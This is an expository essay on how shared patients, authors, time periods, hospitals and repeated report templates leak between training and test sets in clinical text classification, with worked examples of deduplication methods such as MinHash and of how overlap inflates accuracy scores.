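*Comparing record linkage software programs and algorithms using real-world data* found 30,536 pairs of inpatient and outpatient records that agreed on name, date of birth and gender. In 809 of the pairs, the record numbers did not match. The researchers reviewed 86 of the mismatched pairs by hand and concluded that each pair probably belonged to one person, with two different numbers in 77% of cases and a missing number in most of the others.

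A patient-level split removes most of the overlap even when some patients have more than one record number. If 10% of record numbers belong to someone who also has a second number, and 80% of record numbers go to training, then roughly 8% of those in the test set will belong to a patient who is also in training. Those duplicates are worth fixing, but under a report-level split, at least 80% of the returning patients in the test set would also appear in training.

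Mistakenly linking two patients' records under one key is dangerous in a clinic but nearly harmless when splitting data, because both patients go to the same side of the split. Developers can therefore treat two records as one person whenever the name and date of birth match. They still need to check the largest resulting groups. In Marsolo's network, some sources had used dummy social security numbers for many patients, and the team believes this created artificially large clusters of matched records. One such cluster could move thousands of reports into the test set.

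Linkage also works better for some patients than others. Barboi and colleagues tested a widely used matching method on four Indiana data sources. It found 70% to 97% of true matches, depending on the age group, and did worst when fields were missing or conflicting. Any leakage that remains after a patient-level split may therefore be concentrated in patients with incomplete records, and could make a model look better on them than it is.

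Some datasets have no patient identifiers. In *An NLP-Driven Framework for Automated Radiology–Pathology Concordance Assessment in Breast Biopsy*, Esmerer, Nazlı and colleagues (2026) trained models on 766 pairs of radiology and pathology reports to flag biopsies whose result did not fit the images. They had removed names, ID numbers and timestamps before the analysis, so they could not guarantee that each patient was on only one side of the train-test split, and they acknowledge that inflated performance "cannot be excluded". Their best model had an AUROC of 0.999, but the data contained only 13 true mismatches, so this figure would be unstable even without leakage.

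A hospital can avoid this by replacing each patient number with a random code before it removes the other identifiers. Recovering the links from the text afterwards works badly at scale. Alsaidi and colleagues' best program wrongly accepted about 9% of mismatched pairs, a rate calculated from its precision and recall. At that rate, comparing a single note with 5,000 other patients would give more than 400 false matches.

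Patients who move between hospitals can undermine an external test set. Across Marsolo's network, 14.7% of patients had records in two sources. Of the 41 pairs of sources with the most overlap, 18 were unaffiliated health systems near each other, for example within 10 to 20 miles. Pew Charitable Trusts' *GAO Highlights Need to Better Match Patient Records* (2019) reports that match rates between US organizations can be as low as 50%, so an ordinary comparison of records could miss half of the shared patients.

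Hospitals can look for shared patients without exchanging names. In Marsolo's study, each hospital converted patients' personal details into irreversible codes and sent only the codes for comparison. In a check on one regional network and one insurer, matching on a single code made from first name, last name, gender and date of birth gave almost exactly the same overlap as matching on all six codes.

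When some patients have many more reports than others, assigning 10% of patients to the test set may not put 10% of the reports there, and a few frequent patients can dominate the score. The score also becomes more uncertain. If the number of reports per patient varies as much in the test set as in the Mount Sinai sample, the average report has about 11.5 others from the same patient. If the model's errors on two reports from one patient have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the score is 1 + 11.5 × 0.1 = 2.15 times what it would be for independent reports. A test set of 1,000 reports would then estimate the score about as precisely as 465 independent reports.

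Keeping one report per patient, as Cohen's team did in 2014, solves this but changes what the score means, because a patient with one report then counts as much as a patient with 88. Alsaidi and colleagues left out Boston patients with more than 40 notes, who were probably among the sickest. Developers can also keep every report and calculate the margin of error by resampling patients rather than individual reports.

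### Splitting by author

Developers can also hold out authors, time periods or hospitals. The test set then contains reports from an author, period or hospital that the model was not trained on, but some of the patients may still appear in the training data.

| Split unit | What the score estimates | What can still be on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Accuracy on new patients at the same hospital | Authors, templates |
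| Author | Accuracy on reports by a newly arrived radiologist | Patients, department templates |
| Time period | Accuracy on future reports | Patients, authors, templates |
| Hospital | Accuracy at a site that supplied no training data | Transferred patients, authors who work at both sites |

It is uncertain how recognizable authors are from their writing. In *Decoding Clinician Authorial Style* (Zhao, Alili and colleagues, 2026), ten clinicians each wrote summaries of the same 30 patients. On most measures of similarity, different clinicians' summaries of the same patient were more alike than one clinician's summaries of different patients. A language model could still classify whether two summaries had the same author with up to 73% accuracy. In free text, the patient therefore seems to affect similarity more than the author does, but radiologists who rely on personal templates may be easier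 to recognize.

Authorship is also hard to separate from subject area and hospital. In *Natural Language Processing in Diagnostic Texts from Nephropathology*, kidney pathology reports partly clustered by author, and the team could not tell whether the cause was writing style or each author's subject area. In *Personalized Clinical Note Generation from Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2024), a model learned a numerical profile of each physician's style, and at many hospitals the physicians' profiles clustered together. Holding out an author may therefore also hold out a specialty or part of a hospital's house style. Reports with two authors are hard to split in practice. Residents draft reports for many senior radiologists, so a rule that keeps everyone who shares a report on the same side of the split could put the whole department on one side.

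In *Fine-Tuned Large Language Model for Extracting Patients on Pretreatment for Lung Cancer*, Yasaka, Kanzawa and colleagues (2024) split the reports by the radiologist who confirmed them. Their model sorted Japanese CT reports that mentioned lung cancer into four groups, such as "before treatment" and "after treatment". The training reports were from April 2018 to September 2019, the validation reports from August 2023 and the test reports from September to November 2023.

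To keep the radiologists separate, the team excluded 257 cases from the training set, 21 from the validation set and 34 from the test set. It then excluded 72 validation patients and 327 test patients who were also in the training set. That left 3,111 patients for training, 124 for validation and 287 for testing. The model classified 282 of the 287 test patients correctly (98.3%).

The radiologists who had worked there in both periods were the most experienced, so excluding them removed every report confirmed by someone with 16 or more years of practice. The patient exclusions then removed 327 of the remaining 614 reports. The score is a fair estimate for new patients, but over half of the hospital's lung cancer reports that autumn were about people already in the training data. The study has no score for those patients, so it can't show whether the exclusions affected accuracy.

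### Splitting by time

A time split trains on earlier reports and tests on later ones, as in actual use. It exposes the model to new scanners, new templates and changes in the mix of diseases. But it does little to separate patients. By Yasaka's figures, more than half of the test patients would have been in the training set despite a four-year gap. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) rejects purely time-based splits for this reason and splits by patient. It also points out that some public datasets have shifted dates to protect privacy. If the shift differs from patient to patient, nobody outside the hospital can put the reports in order.

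Gondara, Simkin and colleagues (2024) tested a system for the British Columbia Cancer Registry that identifies pathology reports describing tumors the registry must record (*Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models*). They fine-tuned two models on 40,000 reports from 2021 and counted a report as reportable if either model flagged it. They tested the system on 10,000 other reports from 2021, 20,000 from 2022 and 400 from 2023.

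The system caught 98% of the reportable tumors in each year. It correctly classified 90%, 89% and 95% of the reports that the registry did not need. The registry has used it since January 2024, with results similar to those in development.

These flat scores are good news for the registry, but they don't rule out leakage. The team kept the training reports out of the 2021 test set but doesn't describe separating the data by patient. People with cancer often have several pathology reports over a year or two, so some of the 2022 patients were probably also in the 2021 training data. Leakage could have raised the scores for both years by similar amounts. Alternatively, having seen a patient's other reports may have helped the model little, because the words that determine the answer, such as "basal cell carcinoma", are usually near the start of the report. The 2023 sample is small, so its figures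 could be off by two or three points.

### Splitting by hospital

Testing on reports from a new hospital changes the patients, authors, templates and equipment all at once. In *Context-Aware Sentence Classification of Radiology Reports Using Synthetic Data*, Kikuchi, Yamagishi and colleagues (2026) trained several models to sort the sentences of Japanese radiology reports into background, positive findings, negative findings and continuations of the previous sentence. Accuracy was 0.938–0.951 on their internal test set, but fell to 0.783–0.813 on 280 reports, 40 from each of seven hospitals.

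The team generated all of its training and internal test reports with GPT-4.1, a commercial language model, so the drop reflects both the move from synthetic to real text and the differences between hospitals. Positive findings made up 22% of the synthetic sentences and 43% of the real ones, and the real reports were over a third shorter. Shared patients cannot explain any of the drop, since the synthetic reports did not describe real patients. However, the internal test reports came from the same generator as the training reports and probably had similar phrasing.

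When the best model labeled a sentence as a positive finding, it was right about 95% of the time on both test sets. But the share of positive findings that the models detected fell from at least 90% on one test set to about 70–73% on the other.

Studies that used real reports throughout disagree about how much performance falls at a new hospital. *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts* describes a system that read epilepsy notes at the University of Pennsylvania. On notes from the University of Michigan, its agreement with human readers on whether a patient was free of seizures fell by 0.12, but its ability to find the passage that gave the seizure frequency hardly changed (0.90 to 0.89). *Multilingual RECIST classification of radiology reports using supervised learning* reports a substantial fall when classifiers of tumor response were applied to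 another institution's radiology reports, which it attributes mainly to differences in authors' writing styles. *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry* found no significant difference when a model trained at a health system's main campus read notes from the system's other hospitals, even though some surgeons worked only at those sites. Hospitals in one system may still share more habits than two universities do, and picking out the name of an operation may depend less on writing style than judging whether seizures have stopped.

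### What a drop in the score means

A stricter split removes leakage but also changes the data. If accuracy falls from 95% on a report-level split to 80% at another hospital, the 15-point drop is the sum of both effects. The change in data would lower the score even of a model that had never seen a test patient.

*Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (2026) supports the objection, although it used structured intensive care records, not text. Its models predicted when children could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, and were tested on both a random split and a later-in-time split. AUROC was between 0.04 and 0.10 lower on the later-in-time split for five of the six models. Neither split had patients in both the training and test sets, so shared patients could not have caused the drop. The sixth model, which was barely better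 than guessing, improved slightly.

Changes in the data over time can also hide leakage if the later reports happen to be easier. In *Narratives to Numbers* (2025), a study of newspaper articles about economic policy, one classifier had an F1-score of 76.65 on a random split and 77.07 on articles from a later period. The paper notes that the two test sets contained different articles, so the comparison partly reflects which articles were in each.

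Developers can separate the effects by changing one thing at a time. They first hold out a random group of patients, then train a single model on the other patients' reports up to a certain date, keeping back a few of those reports for testing. This gives three scores:

- on the reports they kept back from training patients
- on reports from the same years about held-out patients
- on later reports about held-out patients

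The gap between the first two scores measures how much the model gained from training on other reports about the same patients. Both scores should include only patients with at least two reports from those years, because a patient whose only report was held out does not appear in the training data. The gap between the second and third scores measures the combined effect of changes over time in wording, equipment and patient mix. *Time Matters* (2024) divided biomedical texts, including hospital notes, into four periods, trained a model on one period and tested it on that period and the others. This design can show whether the gap grows as the periods get further apart. Comparing the second score with a fourth, from held-out patients at another hospital in the same years, would measure the effect of changing hospitals.

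## Separating templates and near-duplicate text

A patient-level split can still put identical reports in the training and test sets, because different patients can have the same report. Suppose a department's template for a normal chest X-ray reads, "The lungs are clear. No pleural effusion or pneumothorax. Heart size is normal." A student who needs an X-ray for a visa and a retired man awaiting hip surgery both get this text. If the student is in the training set and the man is in the test set, the developers are testing the model on text it was trained on, and checking patient identifiers won't reveal the duplicate.

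Splitting reports by author or date also leaves shared templates in both the training and test sets, and holding out a hospital changes much more than the templates. To measure how well a model handles new wording, developers have to look for repeated text directly.

### What a model learns from a repeated template

A model that trains on 5,000 copies of this template, all labeled "normal", only has to associate a fixed part of it, such as the sentence about heart size, with that label. That association also gives the right label for the next 5,000 copies, even if the model hasn't learned that "no" negates "effusion". The model may then fail when a radiologist dictates "the effusion seen in March has cleared".

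A model that always gives the same output for the same input will label identical reports the same way. Testing it on 600 copies of a report therefore adds 600 results to the score but provides only one observation of how the model reads.

Suppose that a test set has 1,000 reports, of which 60% are template text and 40% are free text. The model gets 99% of the template reports right and 80% of the free-text reports. Its overall accuracy is

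0.60 × 99% + 0.40 × 80% = 91.4%

Of the first model's 86 errors, 80 are in free text. A better model that raised free-text accuracy from 80% to 85% would score 93.4% overall, only two points higher. The overall score also depends on how much template text the department uses. If template text made up only 30% of the reports, the first model would score 85.7%.

### Cleaning and exact matching

Copies of a template rarely match character for character, because each has its own date, record number and signature. Developers therefore use a program to make a cleaned copy of every report, replacing dates, times, names and identifiers with fixed placeholders, converting the text to lower case and removing extra spaces. "Compared with 3 March 2024" and "Compared with 9 June 2025" then become the same line.

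Replacing measurements as well exposes more templates, but it also makes a 6 mm nodule and a 16 mm nodule look identical, and the size may determine the label. The cleaned copy should be used only to find matches, and the model should still receive the original.

Some repeated text has nothing to do with the patient. *Clinical Text Deduplication Practices for Efficient Pretraining and Improved Clinical Tasks* (2023) sorted repeated passages in two collections of hospital notes into clinically relevant and irrelevant ones, and fine-tuned a model to recognize the irrelevant ones. One irrelevant passage was part of a statement that a physician agrees with the findings. Removing such statements before comparing reports would keep two otherwise different reports from matching just because the same senior doctor signed both.

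The quickest comparison is exact hashing. Identical cleaned reports get identical hash codes, so sorting by code groups the copies together. An ordinary computer can easily do this for two million reports.

Exact hashing misses any pair of texts that differ by even one word, and how much this matters depends on how the text was produced. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) compared exact and approximate matching on 76,400 pieces of LLM-generated clinical text. Exact matching classed 57.8% of them as unique and approximate matching 56.3%, so approximate matching, which is slower, found few additional duplicates. It should find more in a report archive, because radiologists often change one line of a template and leave the rest. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) shows pairs of general texts that exact matching would miss because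 small differences are scattered through them.

### Matching by fingerprints

Cohen and colleagues used a method that tolerates small edits. Their program cuts each line of a note into non-overlapping pieces of n characters, called fingerprints. It then measures the similarity of note B to note A as

(fingerprints that A and B share) / (fingerprints in A)

No fingerprint runs across a line break, so an edit affects only the line it is in. An extra letter shifts every later piece in that line, so those pieces no longer match. The method should therefore work less well on an archive that stores each report as one long line.

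The team used fingerprints to thin out its collection of kidney patients' notes. The program added notes one at a time and rejected any whose similarity to an accepted note exceeded a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.25, it kept 3,970 of 8,557 notes, and the average overlap between two notes on the same patient fell from 29% to 9.8%. Cutoffs of 0.33 and 0.20 left 4,524 and 3,645 notes. Each run took about six minutes.

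Developers could adapt this to a test set by loading all the training reports first and flagging each test report that exceeds the cutoff. They would need to choose their own cutoff, since Cohen and colleagues tuned theirs on narrative notes and excluded template-based note types.

### MinHash and banding

Larger archives need a method that avoids comparing every pair. In *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset*, Shenoy, Kuo and colleagues (2017) worked with more than 10 million notes, which make about 50 trillion pairs. They listed templates among the causes of duplication and used MinHash, a technique that the AltaVista search engine first used to remove duplicate web pages. The textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* describes the idea behind MinHash as compressing large sets so that their similarity can still be estimated.

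1. Break each cleaned report into overlapping word sequences. With sequences of three words, "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" gives "no pleural effusion", "pleural effusion or" and "effusion or pneumothorax".
2. Define the similarity s of two reports as the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. This is the Jaccard similarity.
3. Run every sequence through a hash function and keep only the smallest value for each report.
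4. Repeat with other hash functions, say 100 in all, so that each report has a signature of 100 numbers.
5. Cut each signature into 20 bands of 5 numbers. Two reports become candidates if all five numbers agree in at least one band.
6. Calculate the actual similarity of the candidates and keep the pairs above a threshold.

Step 3 works because each sequence in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest hash value. The two reports have the same minimum only if the sequence with the smallest value is in both, which has probability s.

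The chance of becoming a candidate follows from that. All r numbers in one band agree with probability sʳ. All b bands fail with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

With 20 bands of 5 hashes, a pair with similarity 0.8 has a 99.96% chance of becoming a candidate, and a pair with similarity 0.4 has about a 19% chance. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a paper on multilingual pretraining data, used a stricter 14 bands of 8.

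| Similarity | 20 bands of 5 | 14 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 47.0% | 5.3% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 21.1% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 92.4% |
| 0.9 | >99.99% | 99.96% |

The stricter setting saves time on web-sized collections but misses about one in thirteen pairs with a similarity of 0.8. The looser setting is better for checking a test set, because a false candidate only adds a comparison in step 6, while a missed pair leaves leakage in the test set.

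Most published thresholds are similar. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* used 0.8. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) used 0.85 to clean a healthcare pretraining collection in which some documents had several identifiers. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* also required candidates to score above 0.8 on edit similarity, which accounts for word order across the whole text.

Matching short reports requires shorter word sequences. A 92-word X-ray report with no repeated five-word sequences contains 88 distinct ones. Changing one word in the middle replaces five of them, so the two versions share 83 of 93 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.89. A ten-word impression has only six five-word sequences, and the same edit can leave just one intact, for a similarity of 1/11, or 0.09. Developers who match impressions should use sequences of one or two words, or compare the texts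 by edit similarity.

Step 6 gives pairs, which the developers still have to combine into groups. The simplest rule puts two reports in one group whenever a chain of matches connects them, as *Mix, MinHash, and Match* does. However, the reports at the ends of a chain may have little in common. If A and B have a similarity of 0.8, and B and C do too, the similarity of A and C could be as low as 0.6, and the ends of a longer chain can be even less similar. Shenoy and colleagues prevent this by merging groups only when they can guarantee a minimum similarity between every two members.

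Their rule gives tidier groups, but it can separate two very similar reports, depending on the order in which the program processes them. If the developers then assign groups to training or testing, one of those reports can end up in the training set and the other in the test set. Chaining avoids this but may make groups too large, so it is worth reading a few reports from the largest ones.

### One word, opposite labels

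In the 92-word report, the changed word could be the "no" in "no effusion". Replacing it with "small" changes the label from negative to positive, while the similarity stays at 0.89, above all the thresholds just mentioned. A stricter threshold doesn't solve this, because the same edit lowers the similarity less in a longer report. In a 300-word report, the similarity would be about 0.97.

Removing common words before comparing texts can hide differences in meaning. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, measured similarity by counting words after removing very common ones. The training text "good movie" and the test text "it's still not a good movie" scored as 100% similar. Lists of common words often include "no" and "not", so removing them from radiology reports can make "no effusion" identical to "effusion".

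If developers delete every test report that resembles a training report, they lose reports that mention a "small effusion" in an otherwise normal template, which are among the best tests of whether the model reads the words. If they keep one report from each group of near-duplicates, they may keep a normal report and lose an abnormal one. If they give the whole group one label to save effort, some of the labels will be wrong.

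Developers can solve this by matching reports on their wording and then comparing the labels. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) handles the same problem when it uses language models to compare a computer-written radiology report with the radiologist's. It first pairs "moderate pulmonary edema" with "no pulmonary edema" because both concern the same finding, then records that one is abnormal and the other normal. For near-duplicates, developers can list the words that differ and set aside the pairs whose labels disagree. Accuracy on those pairs is worth reporting separately, since a model that has only learned to recognize the template will get about half of the reports in them wrong.

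### Four ways to treat matched reports

Once developers know which test reports resemble training reports, they can delete those test reports, keep one per template, assign each template group entirely to either the training set or the test set, or keep everything and report separate scores for the similar and dissimilar reports. The table applies each option to the test set of 1,000 reports, assuming that the 600 template reports come from six templates.

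| Treatment | Score | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete test reports matched in training | 80% on 400 reports | Free text only |
| Keep one report per template | About 80% on 406 reports | Variety of wording, ignoring how often each occurs |
| Assign whole groups to one side | Unknown until the model is retrained | Templates and free text that are new to the model |
| Keep all and report separately | 91.4% overall, 99% template, 80% free text | The archive's actual mix, and each part of it |

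Deleting test reports that match training reports is easy and can be done after the model is trained. But it removes most of the normal reports, so the test set will have a much higher proportion of reports showing disease than the archive. This changes any measure that depends on that proportion, such as the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct.

Keeping one report per template gives each wording the same weight. Steimetz, Minkowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Interpretation of Pathology Reports*, did something similar when they tested two chatbots on 1,134 reports from a Brooklyn hospital. They avoided including several reports with identical text, such as cytology reports, which use standardized wording. This made the test more varied, but they hadn't trained the chatbots on the hospital's archive, so there was no local training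 set to keep separate from the test set. If a model is trained on the same archive, the one report kept from a template may still have thousands of copies in the training set.

Assigning whole groups is the only option that measures how a model performs on a template it has never seen. It is also the hardest to carry out, partly because groups vary so much in size. If one normal chest X-ray template accounts for a tenth of the archive, putting it in the test set could double that set's planned size, and keeping it in training leaves the most common kind of report out of the test.

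Keeping both patients and templates separate between training and test sets is harder still. One patient may have reports from five templates, each also used for thousands of other patients. If developers keep together all reports that share either a patient or a template, nearly the whole archive can end up in one group. Instead, they have to discard some reports. They can assign each patient and each template independently to training or testing, then keep only the reports whose patient and template are both on the same side. With 80% of patients and 80% of templates on the training side, and templates spread evenly over patients, 64% of the template reports would go to training, 4% would go to testing, and 32% would be discarded.

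For most purposes, the best choice is to keep everything and report separate scores. This needs no retraining and preserves the overall score. Elangovan and colleagues recommend a finer version, grouping test examples by their similarity to the training data. However, the 99% applies only to templates that the model trained on, so developers can't use it to predict the model's accuracy on next year's new templates.

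### Question templates in emrQA

The clearest experiments on holding out templates used questions about medical records. *emrQA* (2018) introduced a dataset of the same name, with more than a million questions and their answers in clinical notes. It turned physicians' real questions into templates with blanks, such as "What is the dosage of [drug]?", and filled the blanks from annotated notes. Templates that ask for the same information share a logical form, which is a formal expression of what the question asks for.

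The original paper already compared two ways of splitting the data for programs that translate questions into logical forms. One divided the templates before filling in the blanks, and the other divided the finished questions. The neural model made 20% more structural errors when the templates were divided first.

Min, Raghavan and Szolovits (2020), in *Advancing Seq2seq with Joint Paraphrase Learning*, measured the effect on accuracy for the same task. In their "naive" split, questions from one template could appear in both the training and test sets. In their "realistic" split, no test template appeared in training, although training did include other wordings of the same question. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole logical form matched, and averaged the results over four splits.

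In *Entity-Enriched Neural Models for Clinical Question Answering*, Rawat, Weng and colleagues (2020) gave models the harder task of finding the answer in a sentence or paragraph of the note. They also used MADE, a smaller set of questions about drugs and side effects. The figures below for their study are F1-scores for clinicalBERT, a language model further trained on hospital notes.

| Study and test | Test templates also in training | Test templates held out |
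|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues, baseline program | 85.24% | 54.65% |
| Min and colleagues, best of their new programs | 86.55% | 63.75% |
| Rawat and colleagues, emrQA sentences | 82.34 | 74.75 |
| Rawat and colleagues, emrQA paragraphs | 72.51 | 65.45 |
| Rawat and colleagues, MADE sentences | 73.70 | 70.19 |
| Rawat and colleagues, MADE paragraphs | 66.89 | 64.97 |

Min's two programs were 1.3 points apart on the naive split, where templates were shared, and 9.1 points apart when they were not. A team using the naive split to choose between them might well have decided that the new program wasn't worth the trouble.

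The drops are much larger in Min's study than in Rawat's, probably because the tasks differ, although the programs and scoring differed too. In Min's task, a question's template almost determines its logical form, so a program that recognizes the template has most of the answer. Rawat's models still had to find the answer in the note. If this explanation is right, results for labeling normal reports should be closer to Min's, because an unedited normal template completely determines the label.

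Neither comparison isolates the effect of memorizing templates. Rawat and colleagues split the notes before creating the questions and used the same test questions in both conditions, so shared notes and an easier test set can't explain the drop in accuracy. But they held out templates by discarding training questions, which cut the emrQA training set from 198,118 questions to 133,589. Some of the drop may come from training on a third less data.

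In Min's study, 338 test questions contained words absent from the training data, and accuracy on these questions largely determined the overall result. Giving the baseline program word representations learned from a larger set of clinical text raised its accuracy on the realistic split from 54.65% to 67.57%. A current language model is trained on far more vocabulary than either baseline was, so it would probably lose less accuracy.

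Both studies held out the wording of questions but not the templates in the notes. They show that repeated forms can greatly inflate a score, but the size of the drop should not be assumed to hold for radiology reports. Later datasets have adopted the same kind of split. *ECG-QA* (2023), a set of questions about electrocardiograms, has 70 question templates, with seven paraphrases of each for training and validation and three others for testing.

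### Billing codes in Essen

A study from University Hospital Essen shows what can happen when a test set leaves out templates in a real report archive. In *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification*, Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters to list the billing codes for a radiology report. They had 499,601 reports on 124,497 privately insured patients and split them by patient, with 90% for training and 10% for testing. They trained five versions of the model and accepted a code if at least three predicted it.

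The F1-score was 88.6% on the full test set of 50,126 reports. The team also drew 500 of these reports for a comparison with commercial models, excluding any that consisted only of unchanging normal templates. On that sample, the same five versions scored 70.3%.

Arzideh and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between automating routine reports in bulk and generalizing from meaning. That explanation fits the worked example well, but templates may account for only part of the 18 points. Many billing codes are surcharges that follow the hospital's own rules and are not reflected in the report. When the team removed 150 reports dominated by surcharges and took purely administrative codes out of the answer key, the share of correct codes that the model found rose from 74.1% to 86.8%, compared with 88.7% on the full test set. Surcharges therefore seem to account for most of the missed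 codes. Leaving out the plain normal reports may have raised the proportion of complicated examinations, such as MRI scans, among those that remained, and these often carry surcharges.

The F1-score rose only to 74.2% because many of the model's predictions were now wrong. Some of these may have been surcharge codes the model had learned to add but that were no longer in the answer key. The team had also anonymized the sample, which changed its wording.

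A score for the excluded template reports would have shown how much they contributed, but the study gives neither that score nor the number of reports excluded. It does list the exclusion as a limitation. The 88.6% figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants to know how much billing work the model would save, because routine reports are most of that work. It would be a poor guide to how the model handles reports that a billing clerk finds difficult.

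### A fixed normal report as a baseline

Scoring stock text by itself is a simple way to measure how well it performs. Corbière and colleagues did this for models that write reports from images. For each dataset, they made one normal report from the training data and submitted it for every patient, without looking at any image. They counted clinically significant errors, which include both missed findings and abnormal findings that the radiologist's report doesn't support.

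The fixed normal report did better than most of the CT models. The team tested 13 CT models on four datasets, and 38 of the 41 model-dataset combinations were significantly worse than the fixed report. Two did better, both on a chest CT dataset called CT-RATE, where the best model averaged 1.67 significant errors per report, compared with 2.11 for the fixed report. Chest X-ray models did somewhat better than CT models, with 6 of 30 combinations beating the fixed report. On MIMIC-CXR, the best model averaged 2.08 errors, compared with 2.53 for the fixed report.

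A report that lists only normal findings omits every abnormality but adds no false ones. The CT models found at most 38% of the significant findings and added 0.4 to 3.2 unsupported ones per report. Some of these additions look like stock phrases from the training reports. One model's reports mentioned a hysterectomy for 84% of the patients in an abdominal CT dataset, including 86% of those whose real report described a prostate.

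These counts depend on a language model's judgment and on the radiologist's report being complete. Radiologists reviewed 100 errors that the method had called significant and agreed with the method on 75. Some unsupported findings may also be real but missing from the radiologist's report. On two of the CT datasets, however, 43% to 69% of the unsupported findings would have to be harmless for even the most favorable model to match the fixed report.

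Corbière and colleagues suggest publishing the fixed report's error count for each dataset to show how hard the dataset is. The count was 0.38 on IU-Xray, a set of mostly normal chest X-rays, and 5.34 on the abdominal CT set. A model that makes one error per report would therefore be worse than the fixed report on IU-Xray but far better on the CT set.

Models that classify reports can have a similar baseline. A lookup program gives each test report the label that the same cleaned text had in training, or the most common label if the text did not appear there. If it labeled 99% of the 600 template reports and half of the 400 free-text reports correctly, it would score 79.4% without interpreting any of the text. The model's 91.4% is 12 percentage points higher.

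### Templates as part of the job

The main objection to separating templates and near-duplicate text is that radiologists will go on using templates, so the test set should contain them at their usual frequency. The same argument supports drawing the test set at random. Elangovan and colleagues concede that memorizing is not necessarily a disadvantage in real use if the training data are large and varied enough. A model that has memorized the department's normal report will label new copies correctly, and the hospital has no reason to care whether it did so by memorizing.

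The objection is right about deletion, because the 80% score on free text isn't the accuracy the hospital would get and shouldn't be presented as such. But the 91.4% is only correct while the mix of reports and the templates stay the same, and the hospital can't use it alone to predict accuracy if they change. With separate scores for familiar templates and free text, it can calculate the accuracy for any mix of the two.

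Min and colleagues call a test with repeated forms unrealistic because no training set can include every way people might phrase a question. That is a good argument about questions, but a radiology department has a limited number of templates and could list them. A test that holds out every familiar template is therefore unrealistic for that department, unless the hospital plans to introduce new templates or sell the model to another hospital.

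Reporting separate scores needn't mean labeling more reports. Developers can run template matching on the whole archive to measure its share of template text, then label relatively few template reports and more free-text ones. With 100 template reports and 500 free-text reports, and their scores weighted 60 to 40, the overall estimate would still be 91.4%, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 1,000 labeled reports for the same precision.

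## How much shared patients and shared text inflate accuracy

Developers can work out a model's accuracy for any mix of template reports and free text by weighting the two scores. The same calculation works for shared patients. Let w be the share of reports that overlap with the training data, because either the patient or the wording is in both. Then

accuracy = w × (accuracy on overlapping reports) + (1 − w) × (accuracy on the rest)

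Suppose that a model gets 95% of overlapping reports right and 80% of the rest. On a test set where 90% of the reports overlap, it scores 93.5%. In a clinic where only 30% of the reports are on patients from the training data, its accuracy is 84.5%. Subtracting one from the other gives

inflation = (w in the test − w in use) × (gap between the two accuracies)

which here is 0.6 × 15, or 9 points. Overlap misleads only when its share in the test differs from its share in use, and the error can go either way. A patient-level split sets w to zero and reports 80%, which is 4.5 points too low for this clinic.

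A hospital can count how many of its patients return. In the lung cancer study by Yasaka and colleagues, more than half of the otherwise eligible test patients were already in the training data. The gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar reports is much harder to know, and supporters of the different splits disagree mainly about its size. It can't be larger than the model's error rate on unfamiliar reports, so a model that gets 80% of those right can gain at most 20 points from overlap.

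The share of test records that overlap with training data can also differ between labels. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) describes a collection of mental-health posts in which some classes were enlarged with augmented copies, which are artificial variants of the posts. After a random split, 50.2% of the 26,228 test records had a related record in training. The share was 100% for schizophrenia, 99.5% for anxiety, 94.7% for depression and zero for suicidal thoughts, a class with no augmented copies. Differences in accuracy between these classes would therefore partly reflect differences in overlap. The team fixed this by splitting the 149,195 original posts first, then adding only copies of training posts to the training set and discarding the other copies. Developers who paraphrase rare reports to get more training examples need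 to do the same.

### Easy reports and familiar reports

A gap in accuracy between test reports that overlap with the training data and those that don't may have causes other than the overlap. Reports that repeat often may be easy for any model, and patients who return often may have more complicated reports than patients who come once.

*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), which used short descriptions of purchases instead of medical text, shows that the accuracy gap between seen and new items can be much larger than the inflation in the overall score. On a random split, a fine-tuned DistilBERT model classified 54.0% of items correctly if the same text was in training and 29.6% if it was not. Its overall accuracy was 43.8%, so by the mixture formula about 58% of the test items had appeared in training. Retraining the model on a split that kept all copies of an item on the same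 side gave an accuracy of 40.4%. The random split had therefore inflated accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with a gap of 24.4 points between seen and new items.

This is probably because a random split nearly always leaves a copy of a common item in training, so the "new" test items are mostly rare and hard. A split that keeps all copies of an item together also puts some common items in the test set. A hospital that used the score on non-overlapping reports to predict the score at a new site could make the same mistake and expect 30% when it would get 40%.

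The inflation also depended on the model, ranging from 0.8 to 8.6 points across the learned models that worked from the words themselves. It was largest for a program that copies the label of the most similar training text, because that text is often an exact duplicate on a random split. The paper concludes that there is "no single inflation figure to subtract from a published result".

### Direct tests on clinical text

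Katz and colleagues measured the effect of shared patients in their Manitoba notes. The 18 patients on both sides of their random split had one test note each, or 8.3% of the 217 test notes. The team rescored nine models on the other 199 notes. F1-scores rose by 0.53 to 1.95 points, though they should have fallen if overlap had inflated them. Changes in AUROC ranged from −0.001 to +0.016. These changes are small compared with the margins of error. The best model's F1-score was 72.53%, with a 95% confidence interval from 62.40% to 81.82%.

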